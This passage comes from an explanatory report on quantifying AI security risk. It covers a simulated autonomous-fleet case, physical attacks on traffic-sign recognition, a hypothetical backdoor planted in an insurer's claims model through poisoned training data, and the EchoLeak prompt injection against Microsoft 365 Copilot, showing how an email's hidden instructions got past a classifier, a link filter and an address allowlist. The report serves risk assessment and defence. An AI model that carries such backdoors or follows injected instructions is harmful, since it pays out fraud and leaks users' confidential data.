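The central quantity is q, the probability that a block is not protected when an attack reaches it. It corresponds to the 40% success rate in the invoice fraud.

For each simulated year, the computer first draws the number of attacks, which averages 32 for denial of service. It then draws an entry point for each attack. On average, 4 attacks in 13 target the perception block, 8 target the location block and 1 targets both at once. Each attack gets in with probability q. Without new controls, q averages about 0.90 for the location block. An attack that gets in there spreads to the decision block with a probability of about 0.89.

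Finally the computer draws the losses. The financial loss averages €21,000. The location block is out of action for 30 hours on average and the decision block for 54, but only the longer stoppage counts because the two overlap. An attack that reaches the decision block therefore costs about this much:

€21,000 + 54 × €100 = €26,400

The computer simulates the year 10,000 times and adds up the losses each time. A control changes the inputs. For example, patch management lowers q for the location block to 0.04 and the average financial loss to €12,000.

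### Predicting whom the attackers will choose

The cyberterrorists and the gang choose their targets, and two other companies rent out similar vehicles, so the owner needs the probability that an attacker will pick this fleet. Camacho and colleagues estimate it with adversarial risk analysis. In this method, the analyst solves the problem from the opponent's side and puts probability distributions on everything she doesn't know about the opponent (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*).

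The usual alternative is game theory, which looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. Standard game theory requires each side to know the other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic when one side is a criminal gang. Banks and colleagues add that it tends to lead to expensive protection, because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible.

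Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's beliefs, but it needs many of them, about how an attack will turn out once both sides have acted, what the attacker wants and believes, and how the attacker makes decisions. For the last of these, Camacho and colleagues assume that attackers know which controls the owner has installed and choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value to them of its possible outcomes.

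The gang can sell a stolen record for about €100. If the fleet lacks the robust module, the gang expects to steal 330 records on average and estimates that an attack on one block has a 65% chance of success.

0.65 × 330 × €100 = €21,450

The analyst knows nothing about the security of a rival company, so assumes the gang expects 300 records and a 50% chance of success there, worth €15,000. The expected cost of getting caught is only a few hundred euros either way, so a gang with average beliefs attacks this fleet. Once the owner installs the module, the gang expects 180 records and a 15% chance of success from this fleet, worth €2,700, and goes to a rival. Attacking both blocks at once pays somewhat better but doesn't change the order of the targets.

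The owner doesn't know what the gang believes, so the computer repeats the comparison 10,000 times with values drawn from ranges. The share of runs in which the gang picks this fleet becomes the probability of an attack on it. Banks and colleagues call the opponent's choice the most difficult quantity to obtain in practice. Here the estimate depends on guesses about how many records a criminal hopes to steal.

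The module therefore protects the owner partly by diverting the gang to a rival. When an attacker picks a rival, the simulation records a loss of zero, which is correct for the owner but excludes any harm to the rival's customers. Camacho and colleagues hold the rivals' defences fixed, but the benefit might not last if both rivals bought the same module, because the gang would then have less reason to go elsewhere.

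### The loss curve and the best portfolio

The 10,000 yearly totals form a loss curve, which shows how likely the year's loss is to exceed any given amount. A common summary of the curve is value at risk. There is a 95% chance that the year's loss will not exceed the 95% value at risk, so about 500 of the 10,000 simulated years are worse. This figure doesn't show how much worse, so Camacho and colleagues also report the average loss in the worst 5% of years.

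| | No new controls | Best portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | €1,320,000 | €59,520 |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | €1,498,000 | €72,756 |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 0% | 17.4% |

Three optional controls and two insurance products make 16 portfolios, 12 of which fit the budget. The best combines the robust module, patch management and product A. It costs €2,300 and leaves an expected loss of about €22,800 a year. The third-best replaces patch management with the firewall. It costs €1,800 and leaves an expected loss of about €48,200 a year.

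Euros are more useful than words here because a manager can see that spending another €500 prevents about €25,000 of expected losses, and can compare the remaining risk with a tolerance. The prices also show an option that Camacho and colleagues don't discuss. All three controls with product A would cost €3,450, which is €50 over budget. By a rough calculation from the supplement, this option would cut the expected loss from denial of service from about €21,000 to about €12,500. Most owners would find the extra €50, but a risk matrix would not have shown them this option.

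In the same calculation, little of the residual risk comes from machine learning. With the best portfolio, the owner can expect about 1.5 successful denial-of-service attacks a year at roughly €14,000 each, which accounts for €21,000 of the €22,800.

This figure depends heavily on the 32 attempts a year, a number based on how many organisations in the US transport sector reportedly fell victim to denial-of-service attacks in 2022. It is odd to use a count for a whole national industry as the attack rate for one rental company. If the company faced two such attacks a year, the €21,000 would fall to about €1,300.

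### Where q comes from

Camacho and colleagues suggest estimating q for an AI component from a robustness curve, which they call a security evaluation curve. It plots a model's accuracy against the strength of an attack, with a separate line for each defence. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for such a curve in a test on malicious software. The classifier labelled 69% of unaltered files correctly. When the attacker could alter one, two, three or four features of a file, accuracy fell to 53%, 51%, 45% and 42%.

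Camacho and colleagues' own illustration uses a model that classifies handwritten digits. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that would increase the model's error, changing all the pixels in one step. At an attack strength of 0.06, the model classifies about 93% of the digits correctly with any of three defences and about 87% with none. The share it misclassifies, q, is therefore about 0.07 with a defence and 0.13 without.

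These are poor estimates for a vehicle. They depend on the chosen attack strength. Gallego and colleagues found that the same method cut accuracy on the same collection of digits from 99% to 62%, which would make q 0.38. The estimates also assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters, which Gallego and colleagues call debatable in most security settings. Finally, accuracy counts every mistake equally, but misreading a stop sign is far more dangerous than misreading a parking notice.

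For the fleet case, Camacho and colleagues took their inputs from public sources and from two experts on the team, one in cybersecurity and one in financial planning. For a cyberterrorist's evasion attack on the perception block, the robust module lowers the average q from 0.96 to 0.025. This divides q by about 38, compared with roughly 2 for the defences on the digits.

In the analysis, the module also makes attackers less likely to choose this fleet, lowers the insurance premium, and reduces the damage from attacks that succeed. With product A in place, a successful evasion attack on the perception block costs the owner about €34,200 without the module and €5,100 with it. It isn't obvious why fooling a hardened model should do so much less damage than fooling an ordinary one.

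Suppose the cyberterrorists attack four times a year, their average rate in the case, and always use evasion against this fleet's perception block. If we ignore any spread to the decision block, the expected annual loss is 4 × q × the loss per success, where q is the probability that an attack succeeds.

| q | Source of q | If a success costs €5,100 | If a success costs €34,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
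| 0.025 | The case, with the module | €510 | €3,420 |
| 0.07 | Digits, with a defence | €1,430 | €9,580 |
| 0.13 | Digits, without a defence | €2,650 | €17,800 |
| 0.96 | The case, without the module | €19,600 | €131,000 |

If q is really 0.07 and the module does not limit the damage, the residual risk from this scenario is €9,580, about 19 times the €510 calculated from the case's inputs.

The recommendation to buy the module is much more reliable than the estimate of residual risk, which could be badly wrong even if the purchase is right. The module costs €300, but adding it to patch management lowers the premium for product A by €250, so the net price is €50. The module is worth buying if it prevents more than €50 of losses a year, and it would do so even if it were far less effective than the experts think.

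Camacho and colleagues describe their sensitivity analysis as extensive, but they report results for only one parameter, risk aversion, which is the extra weight the owner gives to large losses. When they varied it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, the best portfolio stayed the same, and the second and third changed places above 10⁻⁴. This suggests that the best choice depends little on the owner's attitude to risk, but it doesn't show whether that choice would change with q, the number of attacks or the size of the losses, which are all much more uncertain.

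### Failures that repeat

The simulation includes some uncertainty about q. With the module, q for a cyberterrorist's evasion attack on the perception block follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 195. This is about as much confidence as a test would give if 5 of 200 attacks succeeded, but the distribution comes from expert judgement.

Even this modest uncertainty has no effect on the loss curve, because the computer draws a new q for every attack and the high and low draws average out. This would be reasonable if the outcome of each attack were independent of the others. But Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that software failures are systematic, because the same fault causes the same failure until somebody changes the design. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, at rates engineers can measure. Khlaaf argues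 that component failure rates are even less suitable for machine-learning models.

A printed pattern that fools one of the owner's vehicles will probably fool the others, and it will probably work again the next day. Suppose the attackers strike four times in a year and q, the chance that an attack succeeds, is 0.025. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all four succeed is about 4 in 10 million. If 0.025 is instead the chance that the attackers have found a pattern that always works, the chance that all four succeed is 1 in 40. The expected number of successes is 0.1 in both cases, so the expected loss is the same, but the worst years are very different. Assuming independence is therefore a serious weakness when calculating value at risk, which is meant to describe bad years.

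### Tests on real cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on traffic-sign recognition under more realistic conditions than the digits offer. They tried three published attacks on four car models from brands that sell well in the United States, using printed stickers meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on public sign-recognition models and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars, as most real attackers would have to.

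They tried 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, three times each. The attack worked all three times in two combinations and never worked in the other 28.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Success on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 100% on one car's stop-sign function in one version, otherwise 0% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 100% on the same function in one version, otherwise 0% |
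| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. An owner who took q from those papers would have overestimated the risk for most of the cars and greatly underestimated it for one. Ranking the attacks by their laboratory results would not have helped either, because the attack with the best results failed everywhere.

Wang and colleagues found part of the explanation in the cars' memory. Three of the four models keep a sign in memory once they have detected it and delete it only after driving past. The sign was still in memory 60 seconds after the researchers had hidden it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to prevent detection at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If there are ten such moments, independent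 of each other, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while a false-sign attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 65% of the time.

Memory can't explain everything, though. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled does have it.

The tests have limits too. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They made only three runs per combination, so zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Khlaaf recommends specifying the operating conditions in which an AI system should behave properly and assessing risk within them. A value of q also needs its test conditions stated, because the 6.67% measured at 5 mph in sunshine might differ at night on a motorway.

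It may also need a date. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published 14 months later, describes a new attack that uses an image generator to produce patterns that people see as advertisements or graffiti but cars detect as traffic signs. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the commercial systems of two leading car brands, and 83.3% on average in physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels.

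The 97% isn't directly comparable with the 6.67%, because Ma and colleagues made false signs appear and the earlier tests hid real ones. But in the fleet case, each attacker has a single q per block that covers both kinds of attack. An owner who had set the unprotected q at 6.67% in 2024 would have estimated a loss of about €9,000 a year in the four-attack scenario. With the later figure, the estimate is about €133,000. The number of attempts may also rise, because an attacker can put the new patterns on a T-shirt or the back of a car without tampering with a road sign.

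Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the right sign, but a car that displays the wrong sign could still drive safely. Ma and colleagues also tested the effect on driving. Their attack caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run, whereas the earlier attacks they compared it with caused none. *AD²* (2026) reports tests in a driving simulator where the vehicle's own movements determine what it sees next, a method that is still rare in this research. Disturbing only some of the camera frames made the vehicle drive significantly worse.

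*AD²* also proposes a detector for such attacks, with promising results, but only against attackers who don't know about it. It argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns that would be hard to achieve amid ordinary interference. This is plausible but untested, and defences for language models also face the question of whether they would withstand adaptive attacks. An owner who took the robust module's q from tests like these would be assuming that the cyberterrorists never learn which module the fleet uses, whereas Camacho and colleagues assume in the fleet case that they do know.

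### How much to trust the €22,800

Camacho and colleagues report the expected loss of the best portfolio as €22,834.59. With 10,000 simulated years, random variation is about €200 either way, so the estimate is not accurate to the cent. The uncertainty from q and the attack rate is far larger, as the €1,300 and €9,580 figures show. A better report to the owner would give a range and list the two or three inputs that affect it most.

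The insurance prices are inconsistent with the estimated losses. Without new controls, the inputs imply about €94,000 of equipment damage a year from supply-chain attacks alone. Product A would refund about €61,000 of that for a premium of €600. No insurer could stay in business on those terms, so either the premium is much too low or the losses are much too high. This may be because the premiums and the cost of downtime are for a single vehicle, while the rate of supply-chain attacks comes from accident reports for a whole car brand.

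Insurance also transfers very little of the remaining risk. Denial of service causes no equipment damage in this case, so product A pays nothing towards the €21,000. Product B would cover 70% of the downtime losses, but these are only about €3,000 of that sum.

Readers can find these problems only because the inputs are published, whereas the official had nothing to recalculate in the tax agency's table. The danger is that a busy owner will read only the final figure, which looks far more certain than a description in words would.

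The most serious omission is human life. To model the cyberterrorists' wish for notoriety, Camacho and colleagues assume that the group expects an evasion attack to kill 25 people, or five if the owner has installed the robust module. They value each death at €6 million. The model counts these deaths when the attackers choose a target but not in the owner's losses, although the wider framework includes deaths and injuries among the possible impacts. The owner's average financial loss from the same attack on a fleet without the module is €24,000, plus repairs and downtime.

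Suppose the group attempts one such attack on the fleet every ten years, and the owner has the module, with q at 0.025.

0.1 × 0.025 × 5 × €6,000,000 = €75,000 a year

This €75,000 is more than three times the whole reported residual risk of €22,800. It is very rough, because the five deaths are a guess about what terrorists expect. But an owner who accepts the €22,800 without seeing the €75,000 has accepted only the part of the risk that would appear in the company's accounts.

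## A model whose training data an attacker may have altered

An organisation that builds on someone else's model and data has a harder problem than the owner of the rental fleet, who could test a defence against attacks that researchers had already published. An attacker may have altered the model before the organisation first tests it, and chosen the one input that will make it fail.

An insurer, invented like the tax agency, wants to sort claims automatically. It downloads an open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. The examples are 100,000 old claims that an outside contractor collected and labelled "routine" or "review". Once the model is in use, the system pays routine claims of up to €2,000 automatically and sends the rest to a clerk.

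### The scenario

A fraud ring bribes an employee of the contractor to add 1,000 invented claims to the collection. Each contains the same odd but harmless phrase and is labelled "routine". During fine-tuning, the model learns to treat the phrase as a sign of a routine claim. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For months the model sorts ordinary claims well. Then the ring files 300 false claims of €1,200 each, all containing the phrase, and the system pays out €360,000.

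This scenario can be written in one sentence as "A fraud ring takes claims payments by means of a backdoor in purchased training data, causing direct financial loss." The sentence leaves out the delay between the tampering and the loss, which matters for the controls because the employee may have left the contractor by the time the money goes missing.

The threat source could also be someone outside the ring. The model's publisher could have planted a backdoor before the insurer downloaded the model. A stranger could have posted text on the web, hoping it would reach the model's pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly public text from which a model first learns language.

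### How much work the attack takes

ANSSI and its partners expected poisoning to take significant effort because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient to it. They also said it can be particularly dangerous when a system sorts data into categories, as the insurer's model does.

Earlier research gave another reason to expect the attack to take a lot of work. It assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so the attack would get harder as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens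 (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Inserting 100 poisoned documents into the training data did not produce it, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

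The result also held for fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's case. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

A backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, though. It might disrupt the insurer's work for an afternoon, but it wouldn't pay anyone €360,000. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, or whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

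Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor survived when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. Given 32 tries per prompt, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts that contained an ordinary-looking trigger, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this was tested in a single training run. A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but there is little evidence yet that a few hundred documents on the web would be enough to plant one.

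The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour they want to implant. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) studies a dishonest publisher who releases a fine-tuned agent that secretly sends out the user's passwords. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. An insurer therefore can't treat 250 as a universal threshold below which poisoned examples are safe.

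An attacker also has to get documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used simulated postings to estimate the odds that a comment on a random web page would end up there. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use.

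0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the collection has to try about 190,000 pages. A program that posts comments automatically could do this. Paid advertisements would not work, because their text never reaches the collection.

NIST's likelihood step works well for this part of the attack, but it can't be used to estimate how often attackers try. The estimate also shows that going through the web would be a poor choice for the fraud ring, because it can't know which model the insurer will choose. The phrase "significant effort" fits an attack that needs 190,000 comments, but not one that needs only 1,000 rows added to a contractor's spreadsheet.

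### Why the share of bad data misleads

If the experiments on the number of poisoned examples are a guide, adding clean data can improve an insurer's risk rating while the backdoor works about as well as before. Suppose the insurer rates poisoned data as a low risk as long as unverified claims make up less than 1% of the total. If it buys another 900,000 claims, all of them clean, the ring's 1,000 claims fall from 1% of the collection to 0.1%, and the rating improves.

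The share of poisoned claims affects how hard the poison is to find. If 1% of claims have false labels, a reviewer who can recognise them has a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 300 claims at random. If extra clean data lowers the share to 0.1%, she has to check 3,000 for the same chance, while the attack remains about as strong.

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the fine-tuning data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of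 the others.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and then answers ordinary questions in English because they don't involve number lists. The clean examples contain the same task without any sign of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

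L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they are the same apart from the trigger and the behaviour. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and q at 1, the formula gives these results:

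| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share poisoned | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.03 |

The formula gives the same result for a collection that is entirely poisoned and one that is almost entirely clean, and the dangerous collection is a mixture between the two. It is only a rough approximation, and it can't explain why a second model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Diluting poisoned examples with clean data also has a limit, because the effect weakened again when poisoned examples became so rare that many training steps included none.

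As a precaution, the insurer might reasonably train a trial model on the contractor's claims alone and look for odd behaviour. The trial could find nothing, and the backdoor could then appear once the insurer adds its own claims, which have the same form but lack the phrase. Mixing in general text instead produced no German in the experiment, so it would be less risky.

The evidence comes from small models, nearly all fine-tuned with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The fraud ring may not need the effect anyway, because its phrase only has to work on claims like the ones it planted. Clarke and colleagues also trained an image classifier to misread certain digits when they carried a white patch. The patch almost always worked on those digits, with or without clean data, but clean data raised the error rate on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

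### Malicious files

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two attacks that analysts often group together as "supply chain" attacks. A downloaded model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses them. An attacker can hide a malicious program in the model's files so that it runs when someone loads the model. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, which leaves no malicious program to find.

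The first attack has already happened in practice. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, though some may have been researchers' experiments. One of them gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models there that the site's scanner had not flagged.

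The standard method works well against malicious code hidden in a model file. Some file formats can contain only numbers and descriptions of them, so an attacker can't hide a program in them. ANSSI and its partners recommend using these formats and checking each file's integrity before loading it, which reveals whether someone has swapped the file in transit. Provenance records let the insurer trace a bad model or dataset to its source and find every system that uses it. A malware scanner can miss a new technique, as the ReversingLabs case shows, but a safe format removes the weakness regardless of the attacker's skill.

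Some risk remains because a trusted source may have been "unknowingly compromised", as Kressel and colleagues write in SAFE-AI. They cite the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which attackers put malicious code into the company's genuine updates. A customer who compared fingerprints would have found a match. However, analysts know this problem from other software and can use its history to estimate how often it happens.

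The insurer's poisoned model would pass all these checks because the file format is safe, the fingerprint is correct, and the records accurately name the contractor as the source of the claims. None of the controls examines how the numbers in the file affect the model's behavior.

There is very little real-world evidence of this second attack. Microsoft names no incident, and researchers built the backdoored models in all the experiments described here. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a criminal profiting from a backdoor in a language model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might never find out. If a backdoor succeeded, the insurer would see 300 bad decisions by a model already known to make mistakes.

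### Searching for an unknown trigger

SAFE-AI acknowledges that some risk remains after its controls are applied. Its row on model poisoning lists one control, on managing suppliers, and warns that attacks "may be undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing". For data poisoning, it recommends cleaning and validating the data, but notes that the reference data used for validation may itself be incomplete.

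Filtering might well catch a careless fraud ring, because a program that looks for phrases strongly linked to one label could find a phrase that occurs 1,000 times and always with "routine". The same program would have found nothing in the number lists, which contained no German. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe an attack that survived 11 defences of this kind, including one where another model paraphrased every example. They conclude that defenders should also inspect the trained model.

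The insurer can estimate how often the model fails by testing it. Suppose it runs 3,000 randomly chosen claims through the model and a clerk finds no wrong payment. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about 0.1% of such claims. When a test finds no failures, analysts approximate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of claims tested.

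The test result applies only to claims like those tested. If the ring's phrase occurs naturally in one claim in 10 million, the chance that any of the 3,000 test claims contains it is 0.03%, but the ring puts it in all 300 of its own claims. The model can therefore fail on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary claims and on nearly 100% of the ring's. Testing ten times as many claims would lower the 0.1% limit to 0.01%, but the chance that any of them contained the phrase would still be only 0.3%.

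In tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, one poisoned model made the malicious call on none of 1,000 ordinary requests and on 99.7% of 1,000 requests with the trigger. Its scores on 18 standard benchmarks did not reveal the malicious behaviour either. Hu and colleagues likewise found that their poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

Defenders can also search for the trigger. Backdoored models tend to repeat parts of their poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way. Microsoft's scanner uses this to extract fragments of that data, then checks which ones change the model's behaviour most. The company reports few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It should therefore suit the insurer's case, where the backdoor always produces "routine". The approach is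 less promising when the trigger is a topic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 free samples from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor had anything to do with Harry Potter.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried several methods of recovering the triggers, none of which found every backdoor. The most successful method tested about 24,000 candidate words and fragments and ranked them by their effect. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put that trigger on the list of candidates. A defender would have to include it by luck, which is plausible if the trigger is a single common word but hopeless if it is an unusual phrase.

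*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a better score with a rule that reads the model's weights without running it. The rule identified part of the trigger in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. When the attacker trained the model to evade the rule, traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but the rule no longer ranked them first. An analyst who enters 14 out of 14 as the control's effectiveness therefore assumes that attackers will not know to evade the rule.

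### The insurer's residual risk

For agents that take actions, monitoring the actions is more promising than looking for the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that caught every attempt to send out passwords, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate calls, though they tried it on only one kind of malicious call. The insurer needs a different check because a payment of €1,200 to a policyholder, unlike a call that sends out passwords, doesn't look dangerous in itself.

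This scenario also has no usable likelihood estimate. The expected annual loss is €3,600 if the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 100, but €36 if it is 1 in 10,000. Neither the experiments nor the incident record gives a reason to prefer one likelihood over the other. If the organisation's risk tolerance falls between those two losses, it can't use the estimate to decide whether to accept the risk.

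The size of the loss is easier to control. Suppose the insurer will tolerate a loss of no more than €100,000 from a single fraud. Its clerks audit a random 2% of automatic payments thoroughly enough to expose a false claim, and it stops all similar payments as soon as they find one. If the ring files its claims one after another, the first one audited is, on average, the fiftieth, after a loss of about €60,000. The ring still has a 19% chance of getting more than €100,000 before an audit exposes it. Auditing 4% of payments reduces that chance to about 3%.

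The ring could adapt by filing all 300 claims in one afternoon, so the insurer would have to hold each day's payments until the clerks had finished that day's audits. Customers would wait a day longer for their money. In return, the manager who accepts the risk would have a figure that doesn't depend on anyone finding the phrase. The figure would also be the same whether the backdoor came from the contractor, the model's publisher or a stranger's comments on the web.

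## An office assistant that reads untrusted messages

An attacker may only need to send an email to misuse an office assistant, whereas the fraud ring in the insurer's case had to bribe someone to get at the training data. The assistant answers a worker's questions by searching her mail and files and giving what it finds to a language model. Some of that mail comes from strangers, and if the model follows text in a stranger's message as an instruction, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection.

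The best-documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and described it publicly on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

### One email against three controls

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attacker has no login at the victim's company and can't query Copilot. He can only send an email, which contains no malware and looks like ordinary business correspondence. But Copilot can read whatever the victim can, including her email and the company files she can access.

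The attack starts only when she asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email together with internal documents. The instructions in the email then cause Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Her program opens that address to load an image, without her clicking on anything, and the request carries the details to the attacker. Three controls should have prevented this.

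| Control | Purpose | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Catch messages that contain instructions for the assistant | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| Link removal | Delete outside web addresses from answers | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
| List of approved addresses | Stop the program loading content from unknown sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from other sites |

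Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to controls such as input validation, least privilege and boundary protection from SP 800-53, the catalogue that the tax agency used. Microsoft had installed controls of these kinds in Copilot, so an assessor using the catalogue could have marked several as present, even though there were gaps in the details of those controls.

Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. It is less clear what the fix changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the troublesome links and embedded images from outside content, and the patches reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's answers in some situations.

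No customer seems to have been harmed. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker reached sensitive customer data. A lack of complaints from customers would be weak evidence, since they might not have noticed an attack that looked like a broken image and told Copilot not to mention the email. Microsoft is better placed to know because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but it also has an interest in reporting that no one was harmed.

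### The register entry before and after the fix

Suppose an engineering firm uses Copilot. Its most sensitive files contain the prices in its tenders, and a leak to a competitor would cost it €1 million. The firm estimates a 10% chance that somebody will try an attack like EchoLeak on it in a given year. Its expected annual loss is then €100,000 multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds.

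| | Early 2025, as the firm would have written it | Early 2025, with hindsight | June 2025, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An outsider takes tender prices by means of an email that the assistant reads, causing the loss of a contract | The same | The same |
| Controls | Classifier, link removal, approved addresses | The same, each with a gap | The same, with the known gaps closed |
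| Chance of success | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% to 50% |
| Expected annual loss | €100 | €50,000 | €100 to €50,000 |
| Response | Accept | Keep outside mail away from the assistant | Restrict the assistant or accept |

The analyst gets 0.1% by assuming that each of the three controls misses one attack in ten and that they fail independently. The attack had a way past every control, so the 50% is just the chance that a worker asks a question that brings up the email.

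The range in the last column is too wide to be very useful, but a narrower one would be hard to defend. The firm knows that one attack no longer works, but not how many others would. It also can't inspect the fix, because the assistant runs on Microsoft's servers.

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack, in which one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could make Copilot's search function leak emails, meeting details, files and login codes. The attack used the link to deliver instructions to Copilot and combined this with two ordinary web flaws. Microsoft has since dealt with it. SearchLeak needed a click and used a different way in, so it doesn't mean that the earlier repair failed, but it does make the figure of €100 a year look very optimistic.

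The official severity scores don't measure the firm's risk either, because they describe a flaw in general and leave out the value of the firm's tenders and the chance that anybody wants them. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10. SearchLeak scored 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, though Microsoft labelled it "critical", according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

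### Instructions and data in the same text

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. The article explains why such repairs don't remove the underlying weakness and compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that many security staff take to be the same.

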